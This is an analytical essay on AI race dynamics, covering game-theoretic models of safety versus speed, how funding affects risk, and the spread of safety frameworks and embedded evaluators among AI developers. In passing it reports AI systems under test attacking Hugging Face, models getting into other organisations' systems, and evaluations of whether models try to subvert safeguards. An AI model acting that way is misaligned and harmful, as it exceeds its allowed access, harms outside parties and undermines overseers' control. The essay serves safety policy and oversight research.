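For example, suppose the leader's capability is 0.9, its rival's is 0.6, and e is 0.5. The lead is 0.3, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and runs a 40% risk of disaster. The rival could overtake only by cutting its safety below 0.3, and winning would then be worth at most 0.3 to it. Losing to the leader is also worth 0.3 (half of 0.6), so the rival has no reason to try. If the leader took any more care, the rival would gain by cutting its safety enough to overtake.

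The next table gives the average risk of disaster when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and e is 0.5.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the first row, the risk is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if that is negative, where n is the number of teams and μ is the highest possible capability. A team with more rivals is less likely to win, so it loses less by making its own success riskier. Knowing about capabilities adds to the danger because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close drops precautions to stay ahead.

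More teams can occasionally make the race safer. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. If capabilities range up to 5 instead of 1, so that skipping precautions helps a team little, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

### Four ways money can change the race

Investment can add competitors, as it did when three young AI companies each raised $2 billion in 2025. In every row of the table, the risk is higher with five teams than with two.

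A flood of money can also change the gap between competitors. In the two-firm example, suppose investors have enough money to raise one firm's capability by 0.2. If they give it to the rival, the lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1 and the risk of disaster rises from 40% to 80%. If they give it to the leader, the lead grows to 0.5 and the leader can take full precautions without falling behind. If they split it equally, the lead and the risk stay the same. A herd that funds a whole category can therefore have the opposite effect from a herd that backs one leader, even if both invest the same amount.

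Third, investment can change the prize. If the winner expects $100 billion and the loser $50 billion, e is 0.5. If investor enthusiasm raises the winner's prize to $200 billion and leaves the loser's unchanged, e rises to 0.75 and the leader's risk of disaster rises from 40% to 60%. But if both amounts double, e and the risk stay the same, because e depends only on the gap between the two amounts as a share of the winner's prize.

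Sharing the prize has the opposite effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every developer to donate part of any enormous profit. If the winner must give away half, and developers value a donated dollar at 80 cents, e falls from 0.5 to 0.28, and the leader in the example would choose complete safety. Investors who paid for a claim on those profits might object, though the model suggests that developers often gain from such a promise when the race is dangerous.

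Money can also relieve a shortage that forced a developer to cut corners on safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing and divide it between performance and safety. When computing is cheaper, they can use more for both, but more capable systems may be harder to make safe.

When the developers are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β. α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with computing, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with a 10% chance of causing a disaster doubles its computing for both safety and performance. If θ is 2, its risk rises to about 14%. If θ is 0.5, its risk falls to about 8.5%. Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier AI.

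Jensen and colleagues also consider subsidising computing for only one developer. A small subsidy can raise the risk of disaster by intensifying competition, but a large enough one makes disaster very unlikely, because the other developers can no longer keep up and the winner can concentrate on safety. Subsidising a developer that is much more worried about safety than its rivals usually helps, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more worried often makes matters worse. An investor who backs a developer for being a little more careful than the others could therefore increase the danger.

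Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the effect of money depends on how many firms are racing. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between safety and speed in reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at a critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources may make AGI safer, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three researchers work. Above it, they make AGI more dangerous, and firms may keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them anyway.

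In 2026, investors herded into several rivals at once, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In these theoretical models, that is worse than backing one clear leader, unless the extra money does more for safety than for speed. But the three companies raised very different amounts, so the 2026 herd doesn't match either simple case, and dollar figures alone don't show whether the gap between their AI systems grew or shrank.

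### How much slower would developers go without a race?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) models the race numerically. Three developers go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers and ends when it surpasses top human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

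The danger rises with a model's capability and with the speed of improvement, and it falls as safety knowledge grows. Slowing down gives that knowledge more time to grow before the most dangerous models arrive, but it also means living longer with models that are already dangerous. With Gan's numbers, the benefit of slowing down is usually larger than the harm from this longer exposure.

A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys the future profits of all three. A developer that speeds up considers the threat to its own profits but ignores the equal threat to the other two developers' profits. This ignored threat is the hazard externality. Arriving earlier also improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

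Gan then works out how much hazard a month's delay must remove before a developer will accept it. Hazard here means the monthly risk added up over the whole period. Under a common rule, which sets one research share for everyone to maximise the developers' joint payoff, the threshold is r, the cost of receiving profits a month later. For a developer in a race it is:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of developers, κ measures how much an earlier arrival helps in the contest, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The first term is N times r because each developer takes into account only 1/N of the hazard it adds. With r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the racing threshold is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times the threshold under the common rule.

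| Situation | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, but speed doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
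| Four developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The first row is mostly an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that three racing developers would go that fast. The model therefore shows how much developers would slow down if they were racing for these reasons and the reasons disappeared, but it can't show that they are racing.

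Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if developers first start counting all the hazard they cause, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. The two forces multiply each other, so whichever one Gan removes first accounts for most of the reduction. On average over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

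The result also depends on how dangerous the takeoff is. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then lowers the chance to about 4%. Removing the contest closes 69% of the gap if done first and 20% if done second, an average of 44%, so the hazard externality now matters slightly more than the contest. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, developers don't choose the assumed speed however strong the contest is. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, but Gan argues that the chance in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

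Investment does not appear directly in the model, because computing doubles every six months whatever the developers do. But Gan varies two things that investors might influence, the number of developers (shown in the table) and the size of the prize. In a version where each developer adds a fixed hazard of its own, adding developers can slow each one down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan tested. With the rest of the contest unchanged, reducing the prize from half of the industry's value to a quarter lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, and raising it to three quarters increases the chance to 81%.

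One careful developer reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If it cuts capability research to 0.06% of its computing, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is only 27% of what the common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, and expect rivals to slow down when one firm can convincingly commit to caution. In Gan's model, rivals might even speed up slightly after a small act of restraint if the prize is small enough. An investor who persuades one developer to slow down therefore can't count on the others to follow.

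Gan also concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026 that sets no limit on speed, would not slow the race. Its audits could still reduce risk if they led developers to do more safety research. If developers devote 25% of computing to safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. Under a common rule with the same share for safety, it would be 4%. Developers lose part of the benefit because greater safety makes speed less risky for them, so they raise capability research to 75%.

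These figures assume that each developer picks one research share and keeps it throughout. They leave out customers' gains from better AI and losses to people outside the industry, so the common rule is only the best joint plan for the developers. A rule that also protected everyone else could set a different pace.

### Would greater danger restrain them?

Developers can watch one another and change speed, which Gan's model doesn't allow. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no risk until one firm's capability gets ahead of safety, after which both firms face a chance of disaster that would end their profits.

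Say profits grow by 5% a year if both firms race and by 3% if they pace themselves, advancing only as fast as safety research. Racing adds two percentage points of growth, so both would do better pacing themselves if the risk of disaster from racing were above roughly 2% a year. Each might still race for fear that the other would. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms always race when the risk is low. At intermediate levels, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. When the risk is high enough, mutual racing can't last, because each firm would rather slow down.

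A patient firm is also more likely to choose pacing over racing, because it cares more about the profits a disaster would destroy. Investors who want quick results could therefore push a developer towards racing even if they never mention safety. A venture firm may have this effect if it must show good valuations before it raises its next fund.

Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model, because a firm that can build a more capable AI system and hide it for months can gain a large lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals can increase risk, but they assumed that teams choose a safety level once and can't react afterwards. Those teams can use what they know only to judge how much care they can take and still compete. When firms can react, each can also use this knowledge to check whether the other is keeping to a slower pace.

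*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion. Suppose two developers can each deploy a system that has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the system works, the first to deploy earns $300 billion and the other earns nothing. A catastrophe costs each of them $2 trillion, whoever causes it. Deploying first brings expected earnings of $240 billion and expected damage of $400 billion, a net loss of $160 billion. Letting the rival deploy first brings an expected loss of $400 billion. Each therefore prefers to deploy first, although both would be better off if neither did.

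If a catastrophe were twice as costly, both options would be $400 billion worse, and the advantage of going first would still be $240 billion. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Greater danger therefore doesn't restrain the race, and it widens the range of cases in which developers deploy at an expected loss.

The two papers disagree mainly about what happens when one developer waits. In Tan's model the rival deploys anyway, so waiting prevents nothing, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's the rival may wait too. Money could affect which model is more realistic, because a developer that has contracted to buy computing for several years must keep paying during a pause. Neither model includes these payments.

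### People and language models in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, put them in pairs and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units.

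The winner could still suffer a setback and lose everything. A player who always chose Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the group, and a player who chose Unsafe half the time had half that chance.

The data supported none of the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either.

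The better-known findings come from later exploratory analysis. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For a player who was level in the race and had played Safe in the previous round, the estimated effect would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates suggest that leaders were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

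Every participant had a rival and the same prize, so the experiment can't show whether more competition or more money would have changed their behaviour. Careless play also harmed no one outside the game. The results give some support to the idea that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another, but the pattern would need to be confirmed with new participants in an experiment designed to test it.

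Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026). Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33%, and the three Gemini models between 73% and 83%.

The models had no common response to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). When the prompt described its company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50%) than when leading (63%). Models may also play without keeping track of the race. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. These results are also exploratory, and they are better evidence about these particular models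 and prompts than about how companies behave.

### Has funding pressure changed safety work at a real developer?

None of these models or experiments compares a developer's testing time or safety budget before and after a funding round. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. This risk gives it a reason to hurry whether its money comes from investors or sales.

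Tan cites safety researchers who resigned from leading developers in 2024, including members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, over concerns that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. They knew the work first-hand, but colleagues who stayed may have disagreed, and Tan describes their complaint as being about deadlines in general, not any particular investment. The closest case from an earlier technology is SoftBank's contract with Cruise, which rewarded Cruise for launching, but this doesn't show that Cruise tested its cars less.

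The timing of tests could help show whether money makes developers take less care. If developers cut tests short just before they raise money, they are probably hurrying to impress investors, and easier funding might relieve the pressure. If tests become shorter after a large round, the money may be speeding up the race. Researchers would need the dates and lengths of tests for many models, including those delayed or never released.

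They would also have to interpret the figures carefully. A test that takes five days instead of twenty may be less thorough, or the developer may have automated it. Similarly, if a developer raises its total spending from $5 billion to $20 billion and its safety spending from $250 million to $600 million, its safety spending has more than doubled, but safety's share of the total has fallen from 5% to 3%. Whether its AI models are safer depends on how much harder they have become to control, which is θ in the model by Jensen and colleagues.

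### Do customers, accidents and courts reward care?

The race models may exaggerate the danger if carelessness is bad for business. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe the usual reasons for a company to make safe products. Customers avoid products they know to be dangerous or pay less for them, accidents damage a company's reputation, victims can sue, and regulators may step in.

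Askell and colleagues think these incentives apply to AI but are probably weaker than in most industries. Customers can't easily judge the safety of a complex model, and harm to people who aren't customers may cost the developer little. They also question whether being first is always an advantage. A later company can learn from the leader's research and see what customers want. If these benefits outweigh a head start, developers have less reason to cut corners for speed.

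Self-driving cars give the reply some support. Cruise lost its driverless permits after a serious accident and later lost its funding, while Waymo has attracted a lot of money and kept a good safety record. But a car crash has an identifiable victim, and regulators could take the cars off the road. An AI developer might get no such warning before a much larger accident. Tan also argues that smaller disasters would not stop a race for AGI, because the prize for winning would remain.

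Customers are most likely to reward care when they can see faults themselves. A business that uses AI to write software will notice if the code keeps failing, so making the model more reliable also helps to sell it. In Jensen and colleagues' terms, θ is then low or even negative, and extra money can buy both safety and performance. But the same customer may never learn whether the model would help a stranger make a weapon, so a model can sell well despite weak protection against rare, severe harms.

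Legal liability may work better on a rich developer than on a poor one. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $50 billion of damage to other people, and a $200 million precaution would prevent it. A developer with $5 billion can't pay more than that in compensation, so the precaution saves it an expected $50 million, which is less than the precaution costs. A developer with $50 billion could have to pay for all the damage, so the precaution saves it an expected $500 million, which is more than the cost. In this case, a flood of investment gives the developer a financial reason to take more care, provided that courts would hold it responsible and the damage does not far exceed what it owns.

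## Do developers copy each other's safety practices, and do the copies hold up?

The threat of a lawsuit can make a developer careful whatever its rivals do, but a developer may also be careful because its rivals are. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after an opponent had chosen it. Careful behaviour might spread between companies in the same way. If so, imitation among developers could make AI safer even while investors who follow one another check less.

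Between 2023 and 2026, AI developers published similar safety policies, invited outside evaluators into their offices and signed a joint accord at the White House. They may have copied one another, but they also had to answer for similar accidents and satisfy the same governments.

### Why organisations become alike

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field grow so similar, even when the similarity doesn't help them do their work. They named three causes. The first is coercive pressure, in which governments or others an organisation depends on can force a practice on it. Second, an organisation that doesn't know what works may imitate one that seems successful. Third, people with the same training and professional contacts tend to bring the same ideas to every employer.

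Investors could contribute to any of these. A lead investor could require outside testing as a condition of investing, a developer might copy the policies of whichever rival had raised the most money, and a fund's safety adviser might recommend the same practice to every company in the fund's portfolio.

A practice can also spread because developers adopt it once enough others have. In 1978 Mark Granovetter showed that the outcome can depend heavily on small differences in how many others each person waits for. Suppose there are ten developers. The first will publish a safety policy whatever the others do, the second will publish once one other has, the third once two others have, and so on. All ten end up publishing. Now suppose the second developer wants to see two others go first. The first publishes and the other nine wait, although only one developer's condition has changed, and only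 by one. If a government then persuaded one of the nine to publish, the other eight would follow without any pressure. The number of companies with a policy is therefore weak evidence of how many believe in it.

Late adopters may also benefit less from a practice. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker studied American cities that began hiring officials on merit between 1880 and 1935. A city's own circumstances helped predict whether it adopted the reform early, but not whether it did so late. In 1997 James Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell found that hospitals that took up a fashionable quality management system early adapted it to their own problems and became more efficient, while later ones copied the standard version and gained mainly in reputation.

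### How safety frameworks spread

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first framework that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later.

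By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a frontier AI safety policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

Imitation probably explains some of the early spread of safety policies. Anthropic had hoped that rivals would copy its policy, and in February 2026 it said the policy had prompted similar ones at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But Anthropic has an interest in taking the credit, and in autumn 2023 the British government asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park, so OpenAI was responding to the government as well as to Anthropic.

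Government pressure explains the later frameworks better than imitation does. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the first ten days of that month. Companies that were only copying Anthropic would have had no reason to publish at the same time.

Professional contacts can also make safety frameworks similar. The frameworks resemble one another partly because most cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and half also cover the automation of AI research. Two companies could arrive at that list without reading each other's policies if both had taken advice from METR, which also offers example drafts, according to its *Published company policies*.

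There is little sign that investors asked for any of this. Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic six days after Anthropic published its framework, but neither company has said that either depended on the other. If anything, some investors seem to have adopted the practice after the developers they funded. Amazon published its framework more than a year after Anthropic, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, published its own more than a year after OpenAI. The Paris deadline is a simpler explanation than copying for why Amazon and Microsoft published theirs.

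Some safety frameworks are now mandatory. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company breaks it (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic would earn $1 million in about eight minutes. The European Union's code of practice also requires signatories to submit a framework.

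### How evaluators came to work inside developers

The idea of embedded evaluators, outside organisations with working access inside a developer, spread much faster. One company promised to use them, and a rival was piloting the idea about two months later.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on September 12. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Altman's pledge as a response to Anthropic's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also connects it to that summer's attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by AI systems OpenAI was testing.

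Imitation and independent decisions are both plausible explanations. OpenAI had a serious incident of its own to answer for, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems, so each company might have turned to evaluators without watching the other. But Altman promised the same unusual kind of access within days, which is better evidence of imitation than the spread of safety frameworks.

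Earlier work with outside evaluators had also prepared Anthropic and OpenAI for the promises Amodei and Altman made. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

Anthropic and OpenAI then moved at different speeds. On September 18 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Four days later OpenAI said outside groups would assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms (Constantin, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, 2026). In October Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like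 access. OpenAI named four assessors on November 16 (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, with six staff on site | Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, with six staff over four months | Must involve OpenAI before a serious talk with an employee who isn't on an approved list |
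| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception, over six weeks | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results) | Covers one training run at first, within agreed access and resources |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

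OpenAI's version is weaker than what Altman promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

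The pilot still has merits. Transluce takes no payment, can say publicly what OpenAI refused to show it, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

Anthropic has kept closer to its original promise, but readers of the resulting reports may not learn much more. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that the company can't block METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stresses Anthropic's power to redact. Both accounts fit the report METR published in November on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about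 risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers move faster. That may be true, and withholding them may even be a safety precaution. But outsiders then have to take METR's word for its conclusions on one of the most important subjects, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The report on four companies in early 2026 had almost no important redactions, perhaps because it dealt with misbehaving AI agents rather than research methods that a rival could copy.

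Both companies were raising money, so investors had a reason to care about this. Anthropic was preparing its public offering. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, and Altman had said it would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Either company might have wanted evaluators partly to reassure investors. No public document shows that an investor asked for them, and the incidents would have given both companies a reason to act even if they hadn't needed money.

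### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use. These should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from getting into other systems unintentionally.
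2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The accord creates no new legal duties and has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord mentions that laws might eventually make sense, and Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start".

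*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that companies had already introduced several of the accord's measures, so it mostly formalized practices that some signatories already had. The accord may change more at a company that had never hired an outside auditor or set up a board committee.

The government applied only weak pressure. The White House had told companies to settle the matter among themselves. Eleven days before the signing, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one official said the leading companies "haven't agreed on anything". Signing required little of a company and refusing would have drawn attention, so a company could have signed without copying others or expecting a penalty for refusing. Altman's pledge on evaluators came 17 days before the accord, so the accord can't have prompted it,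 although OpenAI may have guessed what the White House wanted.

Two of the signatories, Google and Nvidia, are also investors in Anthropic. They signed as companies that build AI, and nothing public suggests they used their shares to make anyone else sign.

A common standard can also let a company do less. The accord calls for an outside evaluator but does not specify what the evaluator must be able to see. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its November pilot as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. He thinks the pilot plausibly meets the accord, but worries that OpenAI has quietly replaced a stronger commitment with a weaker one. In Gan's model, the accord also does not slow the race.

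### Form without substance

If a company publishes a safety framework because others have, it may copy their headings but leave out the promises that would require it to give something up. METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks shows which elements have been most widely adopted.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on models in use | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
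| Plans to update the framework | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed not to understate what a model can do | 7 |

All twelve companies promise to update their frameworks, which is easy, but only eight say when they would stop developing a model. Cost can't fully explain this difference, because all twelve also include safeguards on models in use, and those can be expensive. A company can appear in this table without addressing the gravest dangers. For example, the threats Cohere's framework covers are malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, and it does not list biological weapons.

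Even the elements that everyone adopted vary a great deal. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every framework contains something about accountability, yet the median score for governing risk was 20%, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

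These scores measure what companies write down, which may be more or less than what they do. A promise can earn points even if the company doesn't keep it. Scoring also takes judgement, and the criteria build on a framework that one of the paper's authors helped write. A low score is still a problem for outsiders because they can't hold a company to commitments it hasn't made.

The same study contains the best argument for more copying. A company that adopted the strongest version of each practice found among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median. Suppose one developer scores 80% for auditing and 10% for setting thresholds, and another scores the reverse. Each averages 45%, but a third company that copied the stronger practice from each would average 80%. The 54% is probably a little high, because the highest of twelve subjective scores will sometimes be a scorer's mistake.

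The gap between the best practice and the median was widest for governance, at 75% against 20%. For example, Anthropic was the only company to describe an executive in charge of risk in any detail. Rivals could copy that arrangement immediately, so imitation has been incomplete. Copying can't help much with risk analysis, where even the best practices combined would score only 39%.

SB 53 may improve matters less than it seems to, because a legal duty to keep its own promises gives a company some reason to promise less. A company can be fined for breaking a promise to test every model for 30 days, but a promise to test "as appropriate" is hard to break. Stelling and colleagues found such language in most frameworks, including in passages about pausing development, and note that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation.

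### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Developers can also copy one another's exceptions. In April 2025 OpenAI published a new version of its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which allowed it to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release and judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

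OpenAI reasoned that a rival's release might already have made the world more dangerous, so OpenAI's own safeguards would prevent less harm. If anyone can get instructions for an attack from one model, blocking those instructions in a second model prevents less harm. It may still prevent some, because the second model may be easier to use or more capable.

Anthropic, the first company to publish a framework, had put a similar exception in a footnote to its policy in October 2024, six months before OpenAI did. OpenAI may have copied it, or both companies may have seen the same problem.

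If every developer followed OpenAI's rule, none would be the first to weaken its safeguards. But a single careless company could allow all the others to drop their usual standard and be only a little more careful than that company.

Measuring risk against what rivals have already released could lower standards even if no company is careless. Stelling and colleagues report that several developers measure risk this way. Meta's framework, for instance, sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic plan. If each new model is allowed to add up to 10% to the risk from existing models, ten releases in a row could each stay within the limit and together multiply the risk by about 2.6.

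Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped a 2023 commitment to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' abilities. The new version also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. *Time* reported that the company still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

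Anthropic gave several reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace, and those that stopped could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. It promised instead to report regularly on the risks from its models and to publish a plan for its safety work.

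A promise that applies only to the leader has some merit, because a company might keep it. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can take care in proportion to its lead. However, a developer can easily doubt that it is in the lead. If all the developers copied this rule and each thought a rival was slightly ahead, none of them would have to stop. Restraint by one company may also do more good than Anthropic suggests. In Gan's model, it lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57%. But the developers in that model start out equally careful, so it doesn't test the argument about leaving careless rivals in front.

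The scores from Stelling and colleagues predate version 3.0, and METR lists four later versions, up to 3.4. Companies need to revise their policies as they learn more about the risks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision strengthens or weakens a policy without a record of what changed and why. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had already weakened by the end of 2025 without a clear justification.

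### When everyone uses the same evaluators

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI also named Apollo Research and METR among its outside testers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). If an evaluator's methods have a blind spot, every developer that relies on the evaluator shares it.

Suppose four developers' models share a dangerous fault, and each testing method has a 20% chance of missing it. If four evaluators use unrelated methods, the chance that all of them miss the fault is 0.16%. If all four developers use the same evaluator and method, the chance is 20%. On average, the same number of developers would miss the fault in either case, but with separate methods, somebody would almost certainly find it and could warn the rest.

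The Hugging Face attack exposed a blind spot of this kind. Outside evaluators had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, though OpenAI had given testers some earlier versions of its o3 model in 2025. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion, since it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but METR and others had pointed out the weakness long before the attack.

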